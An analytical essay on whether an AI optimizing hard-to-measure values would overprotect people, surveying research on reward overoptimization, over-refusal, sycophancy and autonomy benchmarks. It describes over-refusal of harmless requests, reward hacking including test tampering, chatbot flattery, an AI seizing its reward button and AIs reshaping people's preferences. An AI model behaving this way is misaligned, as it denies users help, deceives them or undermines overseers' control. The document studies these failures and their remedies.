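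*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Smaller chatbots, and chatbots that had moved less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. This is closer to the second link, since an easily detected quality gained influence at the expense of qualities that are harder to detect.

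### How much search the data can support

A newer experiment asks how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

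√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no benefit that the data can support and may make the answers worse. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons in the data.

Suppose, as a rough analogy, that this law applied separately to the city's two goods. The AI has a million comparisons about protection and a thousand about autonomy. The logarithms are 13.8 and 6.9, so the achievable gain in autonomy is √(6.9/13.8), or 71%, of the achievable gain in protection. Having a thousandth of the data reduces the achievable gain by less than a third, a smaller loss than the argument suggests. But the AI runs a single search over whole plans. If the city allows as much searching as the protection data can support, it allows twice the divergence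 that the autonomy data can support.

The law also implies that more data helps very slowly. To double the gain in autonomy, the city would have to raise M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes normally distributed rewards, so it leaves out the rare, enormous errors that make a wide search most dangerous.

Recent surveys use the term reward hacking for the broader failure of raising a measured score without doing what people wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that this happens because training has to compress many human values into one score. The system then puts too much effort into the features that the score still captures, such as length, politeness or a confident tone. They describe a progression from flattering the user to inventing reasoning to tampering with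 the tests themselves, and expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, is more cautious. It reports that in one benchmark DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from it by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that harder optimization encourages cheating within one family of models. But *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale, because different studies give models different opportunities to cheat. The survey also counts putting too little effort into unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking. The city's AI would do this, and it is much harder to detect than a program rewriting its own tests.

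### Lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

None of these experiments measured autonomy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to it in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly rates the *potential* for each problem:

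- Reality distortion potential is present when, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential is present when a user relies on the chatbot to say who is right or whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential is present when a user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

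One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose measure of agreement on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, people had visibly adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me". These last two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice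 may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Training a model on these ratings would reward some of the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues want to reduce.

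They also tested whether optimization makes the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over, sampled 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models (reward models trained on preferences) to choose the best of up to 32. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so this preference model seems to give autonomy little weight in either direction. But the optimization was mild. Choosing the best of 32 gives a d of about 1.6, and a search of that size would also have missed much of what Gao and colleagues found.

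*Who's in Charge?* gives the first two links some support. Thumbs-up ratings are convenient to collect, but they don't measure the loss of autonomy and are sometimes higher when it occurs. However, the people in these conversations lost autonomy because the chatbot agreed with them, flattered them or did what they asked, not because it stopped them from doing anything. The city's AI is supposed to fail in the opposite way, by overruling people to keep them safe.

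The study could hardly have detected that failure. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. This definition covers what Prunkl calls authenticity and mostly leaves out agency. A climber who knew why the crag was closed, and still resented it, would count as fully empowered. In the test with 32 answers, a refusal could count as a good answer.

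### A benchmark for human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define agency as the capacity to shape one's own future by acting on purpose, and test whether chatbots support it. They examine six behaviours:

- Ask Clarifying Questions: the user leaves out something essential, and the chatbot should ask for it.
- Avoid Value Manipulation: the user has a strange but harmless value, and the chatbot should respect it.
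- Correct Misinformation: the user's message contains a factual mistake, and the chatbot should point it out.
- Defer Important Decisions: the user wants the chatbot to make a major life decision, and the chatbot should leave it to the user.
- Encourage Learning: the user asks for help without being told the answer, and the chatbot should guide them.
- Maintain Social Boundaries: the user proposes a personal or professional relationship, and the chatbot should decline.

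For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages and rated their quality, and Sturgeon and colleagues kept a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored the answers of 25 chatbots. Each answer started with 10 points and lost some for each listed fault it contained. Average scores for the six behaviours ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

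The next table averages the results over each developer's models, which date from February 2024 to August 2025.

| Developer | All six behaviours | Defer Important Decisions | Avoid Value Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | 60% | 25% |
| xAI | 38% | 18% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 26% | 48% |
| Google | 32% | 43% | 50% |
| Meta | 29% | 30% | 56% |

The last column is the most relevant to overprotection. In these tests, a user who cares a great deal about something unusual, such as palindromes, has to choose between an option that honours this and one that pays better. A chatbot loses points for steering the user towards the money. Anthropic's models did this most, although they scored highest overall. They may have learned a general habit of questioning what users want, which helps when a user is about to hand over a major decision but not when the user just has odd tastes.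 But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did well in both situations, with the best score of all 25 models for leaving decisions to the user (81%) and one of the best for respecting unusual values (65%).

Most of the other low scores came from chatbots that were too obliging. Typically, they hesitated over a life decision but recommended a course of action anyway, or gave a full solution to a student who had asked for hints. As in the Claude conversations, people lost agency mostly because the chatbot complied with them or flattered them.

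People can also disagree about what counts as supporting agency. A chatbot scores well when it declines to make a decision the user has explicitly asked it to make, or declines a relationship the user wants. Someone with a strict view of autonomy could call both refusals paternalistic. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that any list of behaviours will fail to match some people's idea of agency, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

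o3's marks agreed moderately with those of 468 people, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual people agreed even less with the average of the others, at 0.32. This is a small piece of evidence for measurement asymmetry, since people would probably disagree much less about which patients had fallen out of bed. The tests are also in English, written by an AI, and limited to one message and one answer, whereas dependence on a chatbot can take months to develop.

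### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

Refusals are the closest thing in current chatbots to restricting people's choices to prevent harm. Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 models. One of the stricter models, Llama-3-8B, complied with 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones. In one case, it declined to create a website because the content would be "debatable".

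In this audit of 21 models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. If safety always required limiting users' freedom, the models that refused the most harmless requests should have complied with the fewest harmful ones. With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, so a moderate trade-off isn't ruled out.

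Other evidence points to a strong trade-off. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 32 leading models in which those with higher safety scores also refused far more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89. That study and the audit used different models and measures. The audit may also have mixed good models with models that are poor at both tasks, which would hide a trade-off among the best. Like a city that still has junctions to rebuild, a badly calibrated model has not reached the frontier and can improve at both tasks, so today's over-refusal may not be necessary for safety.

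Training can also reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares different ways of wording the refusals that a model learns from. Models answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful when their training refusals gave only the reason, without a statement of refusal, or when those refusals addressed the specific request. Human judges in this study also counted an answer as a refusal if it lectured the user about risks instead of helping.

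Over-refusal usually has a different cause from overprotection, though the two look alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* suggests that over-refusing models react to superficial signs of danger without considering what the user intends. When a model refuses to build a website with debatable content, there is no life at stake for it to overvalue. In terms of the climbing ban, the model overestimates the harm rather than giving it too much weight. Many refusals are also meant to protect other people, such as the possible victims of a weapon or a fraud, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat someone who endangers only themselves.

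The standard tests also miss some lost freedom, because they count a refusal as a mistake only if the request is harmless. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and finds that models refuse as though every rule deserved obedience. These requests do involve breaking a rule, so a benchmark of harmless requests wouldn't count the refusals as errors.

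### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT in 2025 fit the argument more closely, because the users were mainly a danger to themselves. The trouble began in April, when OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it because it had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that limited flattery. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

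Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in early September OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. The company also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that on 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognize and support people in distress.

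OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that 65% to 80% fewer of ChatGPT's answers now fell short of the company's standards. The experts' own evaluations found a smaller improvement, a 39% to 52% drop in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, an older model, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

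OpenAI also estimated that in a typical week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these groups at about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that the estimates are rough and that the groups overlap.

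Emotional dependence is arguably a loss of autonomy, so here a company did count one, although it is again a loss caused by a chatbot being too agreeable. None of these figures includes the losses caused by protection, such as when someone wanted to talk through a bad week and was given a crisis line number instead.

OpenAI noticed such losses anyway. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that OpenAI would be able to relax the restrictions in most cases. He didn't estimate how many people the restrictions had affected or how much they had lost.

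This is probably the best current example of the pattern in the argument. A few terrible, well-documented events led OpenAI to restrict a very large number of people, and the company had numbers for the danger but only a general impression of what users would lose. It is still weak evidence about an AI's own values, because people chose the restrictions, and they were facing a lawsuit and had reasons to be cautious besides the numbers. It is also far from clear that the restrictions went too far, since preventing even a few suicides might justify a lot of mildly annoying conversations.

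### What the developers' rules say about autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents discuss the trade-off between welfare and autonomy without assigning numerical weights. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also care about their long-term wellbeing. Under the same document, Claude should generally err on the side of autonomy when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves. A Claude model that followed this rule would help someone plan a dangerous solo climb, perhaps after mentioning the danger.

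OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar position on ordinary adults. Under its 2025 versions, the model should speak up when a user's plans seem to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then generally accept the user's decision. The October 2025 update added more protective rules for people in distress. According to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs related to mental distress, and respond safely to possible signs of delusion or mania. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put safety first even when it conflicts with goals such as intellectual freedom.

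So neither company has instructed its models to protect competent adults from themselves no matter how much autonomy they lose. The difficult cases are those in which the model must judge whether the user is a competent adult. If it wrongly concludes that someone is in crisis, or is 16, it applies rules that favour protection instead of rules that favour autonomy. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come first for people in acute crisis, and they found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. A model that mistakenly detected such signs in 1% of the other conversations would wrongly treat about three people as vulnerable for every person who was.

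The evidence on whether models' behaviour follows these documents is only indirect. The Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution. Sturgeon and colleagues later ran 600 of their tests on nine models from 2026, with different standing instructions. One instruction was to support the user's autonomy, and another was to carry out requests directly and without unnecessary caveats. All nine models scored higher with the first than with the second, by 6.5 to 21.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71% with no instruction and 83% when told to support autonomy.

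However, the effect varied between models. On respecting strange values, Opus 4.8 scored 35 points higher when told to support autonomy than when told to be direct, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 8 points lower. The instruction also named several of the behaviours that the benchmark measures, so part of the improvement came from the models simply following the instruction. These models can evidently respect people's choices more than they do by default, but telling them to doesn't always work.

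## Whether the bias would be corrected

An AI able to run a city could presumably read the hospital trials, notice that nobody records the climbs that don't happen, and conclude that its information about autonomy is poor. It might then correct itself by discounting its noisiest estimates, learning enough about people's minds to measure autonomy properly, or treating their objections as evidence that it has made a mistake. If none of these is reliable, the designers could build the AI differently so that the bias does less damage.

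### Discounting noisy estimates

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is Bayes' rule. Instead of taking an estimate at face value, the AI combines it with what it already knew about plans of that kind. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, this gives

corrected estimate = typical value + k × (raw estimate − typical value)

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of true values and errors. The noisier the estimate, the smaller k is, and the closer the AI stays to the typical value.

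*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that correcting the bias removes the predictable disappointment and sometimes also leads to better choices. In its example, true values vary by about 1, but every measurement is either 10 too high or 10 too low. A reading of 11 almost certainly comes from a true value near 1 with an error of +10, so someone who knows this error pattern can remove nearly all of the noise.

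The correction can also prevent the bad choice made by the AI that had 900 familiar plans, each worth +1, and 100 new regimes, each worth −1. Its estimates were typically off by about 0.3 for the familiar plans and 2 for the regimes. Suppose it initially expects any plan to be worth 0, give or take 1.

| How the AI treats its estimates of new regimes | Best-looking familiar plan | Best-looking new regime | Choice |
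|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no correction to any estimate | 2.0 | 4.0 | New regime |
| It corrects for a typical error of 2, which is right | 1.8 | 0.8 | Familiar plan |
| It corrects for a typical error of 0.3, which is wrong | 1.8 | 3.7 | New regime |

The AI could easily make the mistake in the last row, because it has no record of its errors about untried regimes and might assume that those errors resemble its errors about speed limits. It could correct this assumption by imposing a few regimes and measuring the effect on people's autonomy, but it measures autonomy badly.

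If the AI never considers the possibility that its errors are as large as 2, Bayes' rule can't lead it to the right answer. Demski and Garrabrant call the missing condition realizability: the truth must be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Armstrong's condition that the right objective be one of the candidates is the same requirement, applied to values. Without realizability, a Bayesian reasoner may keep changing its mind forever, and it may badly estimate things it can't observe directly, such as autonomy. Demski and Garrabrant add that the exact calculation is very often too demanding to carry out.

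They also doubt that any set of prior beliefs would stay reliable under a strong search. The search looks for plans that seem good according to those beliefs, so it tends to find the plans that the beliefs are most wrong about. Human judgment has the same problem. If an AI judged every plan exactly as a wise mayor would, it could still search a billion plans and find one that the mayor would wrongly approve.

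Bayes' rule doesn't favour autonomy in particular either. Suppose climbers report that a ban would take away 30 units of autonomy, and it would provide 20 units of protection. Similar bans typically take away 6 units of autonomy, and half of the variation in such reports is noise. The corrected loss is 6 + 0.5 × (30 − 6) = 18, which is less than the 20 units of protection, so the AI approves the ban. If the climbers' report was accurate, the correction led the AI to approve a ban that takes away more than it provides. The regression on noisy readings went wrong in the same way, by treating a harsh policy as probably milder than it looked.

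### Measuring autonomy better

A very capable AI might not have to rely on noisy estimates. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, collect some signs of what may become possible. Computers can already judge people's personalities at least as well as other people can. Researchers have used brain scans to predict, better than chance and several seconds in advance, which of two buttons someone would press. Mitelut and colleagues also extrapolate that by 2050 researchers may be able to record 0.1% to 1% of the neurons in a person's cortex.

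An AI with data like these might learn how much a Sunday at the crag means to each climber, which would remove much of the measurement asymmetry. It would still lack a common unit for comparing residents' preferences. One resident might gladly accept a 1% risk of death for a lifetime of climbing, while another might think this insane, and even a perfect model of both minds wouldn't settle how much weight the city should give each. The AI would also have to watch the residents closely, which many of them would regard as a loss of autonomy in itself.

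A bigger problem is that knowing about a bias doesn't give an AI a reason to correct it. Suppose a climbing ban would do more harm than good, but the city's records will understate the lost autonomy so badly that the ban looks worthwhile. Any sufficiently capable AI will realize that the records are wrong, but it will reject the ban only if its objective is the residents' welfare. If its objective is the score in the records, it will impose the ban anyway. AIs with these two objectives make the same choices wherever the records are accurate, so ordinary testing might not distinguish them.

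Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme version of this. Programmers press a reward button whenever they like what an AI has done, and the AI learns to maximize its reward. Once it is clever enough, its best strategy is to seize the button. They contrast it with a design by Daniel Dewey, in which the AI judges the outcomes it predicts by its current estimate of what people want. People don't want it to seize the button, so that plan gets a low score. The AI can also keep improving its estimate as it learns, so it would use better information about autonomy to correct itself. But its designers would have to specify what it is learning about, including which things in the world are people and what counts as evidence of their wishes.

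### Objections as evidence

The residents could supply some of that evidence by complaining. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that closing the crag has seriously harmed the climbers, and it asks a randomly chosen climber whether they object. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented, and the rest follows from Bayes' rule.

| Year after the closure | Chance of an objection if it did harm | Chance of an objection if it didn't | Belief in harm after an objection | Belief in harm after no objection |
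|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Tenth | 25% | 20% | 56% | 48% |

The answer is informative in the first year but hardly at all by the tenth, because most climbers have adapted by then. An AI that understands adaptive preferences will rely on the earlier answers. But if the AI still uses the first year's percentages, it will treat silence as strong evidence that the closure did no harm, and the probability it assigns to harm will drop to 20%.

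A partial solution is to get evidence from people the policy hasn't changed. Demski and Garrabrant describe research by Everitt and colleagues on decoupled feedback, in which information about how good a situation is comes from a different situation. The city could ask climbers before it closes the crag, or ask climbers in a town where the crag is still open. The closure wouldn't have influenced their answers, though they could still be wrong, like the smokers who hated smoking bans and later felt grateful for them.

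The AI may also have an incentive to influence the answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. An AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences could be motivated to hand it out, because the new preferences are easy to meet. Mitelut and colleagues expect a more ordinary version, in which an AI that seeks people's approval gradually makes their goals simpler and more predictable. They also point out that people can be mistaken in feeling that they are in control, so they might not object even when they have lost a great deal.

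An AI also can't simply obey every objection. Some drivers resent seat belt laws, but repealing those laws would kill people. To judge which objections should prevail, the AI has to estimate how much autonomy the objectors are losing, and those are the estimates that were biased in the first place.

### Whether people would notice

Even if the AI never corrected its bias, the people using it might. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a late-2010s reply to Christiano's essay, defends this idea with a story about George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimization problems. In the story, Dantzig used the method to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the computer prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After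 several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. The critique suggests that people often try a new tool on everything and then quickly notice where it doesn't work.

Dantzig had two advantages that the city may lack. The computer could only recommend vinegar, and he was free not to drink it. It was also obvious that 500 gallons was too much. If a city became slightly more restrictive each month, its residents would see no single change that was so obviously a mistake.

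The critique's second objection is that Christiano's kind of failure should have become visible well before AI is as capable as people, yet machine learning was already in wide use and no such failure seemed to be happening. That is harder to maintain now that OpenAI has had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT because training on users' ratings had made it flatter them. But OpenAI acted within days, which gives some support to the claim that people notice such failures. People have been much slower to respond to less obvious losses. Hospitals used bed alarms for years before anyone ran a large trial of removing them, and American nursing homes gave up most physical restraints only after a law made them count the restraints.

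The critique's last objection is that Christiano has no special reason to focus on how easy things are to measure. Machine learning also does badly when data are scarce or when it has to work out what causes what, and one could tell a similar story about either weakness. This may be a fair criticism of Christiano's general claim, but it does little to answer the concern about the city, where autonomy is hard to measure, data about it are scarce, and it's hard to say what caused someone to lose it.

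Another reason for optimism is that slightly wrong values, which some people fear would ruin the future, might not do so if they include respect for other people's autonomy. An AI with such values would want each person to run their own part of the world, and might even help them defend it. Its mistakes about climbing would then matter very little. Suppose it thinks that a ban would reduce the climbers' autonomy by 12 units, when the true figure is 30. It may impose the ban if it makes the decision itself, but it never uses the figure if it leaves the decision to the climbers. It also wouldn't have to be a gentle or lazy optimizer, since it could work as hard as it liked at keeping people independent.

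This works only if respect for autonomy determines *who decides*. If the AI instead weighs respect against saved lives as one more good, it can still give respect too little weight. The AI could also be slightly wrong about what respect requires. It might respect only decisions that are "really" someone's own, and conclude that many aren't. Or it might conclude that because a climber's death affects her family and the rescue team, the decision to climb isn't hers to make. Even an AI that begins with the right kind of respect might reject it after thinking further about its values.

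### Adding a separate term for agency

Mitelut and colleagues don't want to rely on an AI working out for itself that agency matters. They argue that designers should give agency its own term in the objective. This addresses the second link of the argument, the one about weights. In slightly simplified notation, the AI chooses the action with the highest

approval + Σ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ)

Approval is the AI's estimate of how a human would rate the action, given what that human asked for. Each gᵢ is a goal that someone could pursue, and f(gᵢ) is its value after the action, which depends on how good the goal is for the person and how able they are to achieve it. Uᵢ is 1 if the goal's value stayed the same or rose, and ζᵢ if it fell. The sum includes the goals of everyone the action affects.

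Mitelut and colleagues added ζ because a simple sum would allow large gains in some goals to justify the complete loss of others. But their formula doesn't actually prevent this, if a goal that people can no longer achieve has a value of zero. Suppose the residents have two goals and ζ is 0.5:

| Plan | Value of climbing | Value of hiking | Simple sum | Sum with ζ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
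| Restrict the crag and improve the trails | 6 | 15 | 21 | 18 |
| Close the crag and improve the trails further | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Under this formula, the AI rejects the restriction but approves the closure, because ζ multiplies what is left of climbing, and the closure leaves none. This is easy to fix by having the AI instead subtract one extra unit for every unit that a goal loses. The two plans then score 17 and 11, and the AI rejects both.

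The designers still have to decide how large the penalty should be. Mitelut and colleagues want to allow for one so large that no economic gain could compensate for a loss of agency. An AI with that penalty might refuse to put up a guard rail because it would spoil one person's favourite place to sit, and people would die. A smaller penalty is another weight that the designers could get wrong. The designers also have to estimate f for every goal of every person far into the future. Mitelut and colleagues admit that this would take an enormous amount of computation, and suggest starting with something simpler, such as checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

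Mitelut and colleagues support their argument with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options with equal average rewards. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each option, the person was still using all four after 10,000 choices. They then added an AI that recommended the option it thought the person valued most and made that option slightly more attractive. Each nudge was only 1/200 as large as the random influences, yet the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

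Random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel, so after 10,000 of them a value has typically moved by 100 or less. If 10,000 pushes of size 1/200 all go in the same direction, they move it by 50. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, the person's options disappeared more slowly when the AI couldn't update its view of what the person valued. The person also kept more options when there was a hard limit on how far the AI could change an option's value, a result the researchers call trivial. The simulations show how a small but steady influence can narrow people's choices, but they assume that the AI has this influence, and the simulated AI's motive has nothing to do with safety.

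### Choosing from ordinary plans

The third link says that strong optimization enlarges errors, so designers could make the AI search less hard. A quantilizer does this in a precise way. Demski and Garrabrant describe how it works:

1. The designers choose a collection of plans that they trust on the whole, though not individually. In the city, these might be the plans that the present council could plausibly adopt.
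2. The AI ranks the plans by its objective and keeps only the top fraction, f.
3. It picks one of those at random.

If the AI's average error over the whole collection is at most c, it will overestimate the plan it picks by at most c/f on average. For example, 1,000 plans with an average error of 0.1 have a total error of 100 units. In the worst case, all 100 units are overestimates of the top 10 plans. An AI that picks from the top 1% then overestimates its choice by 10 units on average, which is 0.1/0.01. Designers who can tolerate an average overestimate of 2 units should set f to 0.1/2, or 5%.

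A quantilizer would solve the problem of rare blunders, which affected one plan in 1,000 and made the AI's choice from 10,000 plans worth nothing on average. Suppose the AI instead picks at random from the top 5%, or 500 plans. About 10 of these are blunders, so it has only a 2% chance of picking one, and its choice is worth about 2.0 on average. Searching a million plans doesn't make this worse if the AI still picks from the top 5%.

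The drawback is that a quantilizer seldom finds the best plans. The best of those 10,000 would have been worth about 3.9. A new way of running ambulances might save 100 lives a year but make up only one in 100,000 of the plans that a council could adopt. If f is 5%, the AI has a one in 5,000 chance of choosing it, so those 100 people will almost certainly die, whereas an AI that maximized its objective might have saved them.

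Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted plans would come from, and how anyone would know c. Ordinary practice can already be overprotective. A quantilizer that learned from hospitals where some wards put an alarm on every patient would keep choosing alarms. They also worry that designers could keep adjusting f towards stronger optimization, with results that may look better each time, until the AI suddenly fails. A quantilizer that designs a successor or improves itself has no particular reason to make the new version a quantilizer too.

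### Stopping early

Designers could also let the AI optimize but make it stop before the error in its objective does damage. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop in the artificial worlds where they had studied Goodhart's law. They noticed that as an AI improves its behaviour, it tends to gain less and less proxy reward for each further change of the same size. Their rule is to stop when

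gain in proxy reward / size of the change < sin θ × |R|

Here |R| is the length of the proxy reward vector, and θ is the largest angle the designers think there could be between it and the true reward. Past this point, at least one reward within that angle of the proxy would start to fall, and it might be the true one.

The rule would have prevented the loss on the flat frontier, where each unit of protection took away 1.1 units of autonomy and the AI gave protection a weight of 0.55 and autonomy 0.45 instead of weighting them equally. The wrong weights are 5.7 degrees from the right ones, which makes the threshold about 0.071. An exchange of size 1 gains the AI only 0.037, which is below the threshold, so the AI never starts trading and the residents keep their autonomy.

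Suppose the designers aren't sure how wrong the weights are and allow for an error of 10 degrees. The AI then refuses every exchange that would take more than 0.86 units of autonomy per unit of protection, although the residents should accept any that takes less than 1 unit. The city therefore misses some worthwhile safety measures, and people die who could have been saved. A city that measures autonomy badly will find it hard to know how wrong its weights are, and if it allows for a large error to be safe, it will save fewer lives.

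Karwowski and colleagues found that early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward in their experiments, though most of the experiments had no fall to prevent. Stopping early also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world and its size. The loss was smaller when the angle was small, but if designers choose too small an angle, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all. They suggest using expert judgment to estimate the angle. They also suggest treating the stopping point as a sign to learn more about what people want, which could be a smaller sacrifice than giving up on further progress.

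Neth describes an informal version, called chill optimization, that needs no angle. People let the AI pursue the best proxy they have and watch how things go. When life starts to get worse, they switch the AI off, build a better proxy and try again. They need to be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly.

Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy but sees several difficulties. The harm may appear long after the policy that caused it, and people may not be able to tell whether the AI or something else is to blame. The AI also has to let people switch it off. In the city, the first effect people noticed would be fewer funerals, and most residents would reasonably conclude things were going well. By the time they felt less free, they might have adapted. Stopping early is therefore a better defence against sudden failures than against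 a slow loss of autonomy.

The AI could also keep optimizing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it can reach the best achievable state if its designers keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes where a small increase would currently do the most good and the least good. Neth objects that designers who could measure all that wouldn't need a proxy.

### Rights and consent

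Every design so far allows the AI to weigh a climber's freedom against her safety. The designers could forbid this for certain choices, such as whether a competent adult climbs or hikes alone. The AI could warn her, sell her a better rope or improve the rescue service, but it couldn't stop her, whatever its estimates. This deals with the second link, because an error in a weight has no effect if the AI never uses that weight. It also removes some exchanges from the trade-off frontier in the fourth link.

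Philosophers have defended this kind of rule for reasons unrelated to measurement. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes a division of morality into the morality of humanity, which is about promoting others' welfare, and the morality of respect, which limits what we may do to people because rational agents have authority over their own lives even when they use it imprudently. On this view, an AI that correctly calculated that a ban would make a climber better off would still have no right to impose it.

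If the AI must respect a right to take such risks, some people will die whom it could have saved. At the crag, this means one climber every ten years. A right to smoke or to eat badly would lead to far more deaths, and some of the people who died would have been grateful if someone had stopped them. Designers could let the AI override a right when enough lives are at stake, but then it would again have to compare the lives with the lost freedom, using its bad estimates of autonomy.

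*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* warns that moral rules of this kind are "no royal road to safe AI" and may create safety risks. It also points out that designers may succeed only partly in giving an AI the morality they intended. Partial success is dangerous with a strong optimizer, because it will search for whatever the rules still permit. An AI that isn't allowed to forbid climbing could still cancel the bus to the crag, let the road fall apart, or gently persuade people that climbing is foolish. Closing these loopholes requires a good definition of autonomy, and philosophers don't agree on one.

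Requiring consent is more flexible than a fixed list of rights. The AI could restrict a person only if that person wants the restriction and understands what it involves. A hospital could offer each patient a bed alarm and respect the answer. If everyone on a full 30-bed ward refused, the best estimate from the randomized studies is that the ward would have about two more falls a year. Many patients might accept that increase in order to get up without setting off an alarm.

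Consent works less well for decisions that people have to make together. The city can't set a separate speed limit for each resident, and if everyone had to agree, one reckless driver could veto any limit at all. The city could hold a vote instead, but the majority might vote to close a crag that only 1% of residents use. Consent also means less when the AI is much cleverer than the person it is asking. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an AI to an adult helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the adult asks the questions in the right way.
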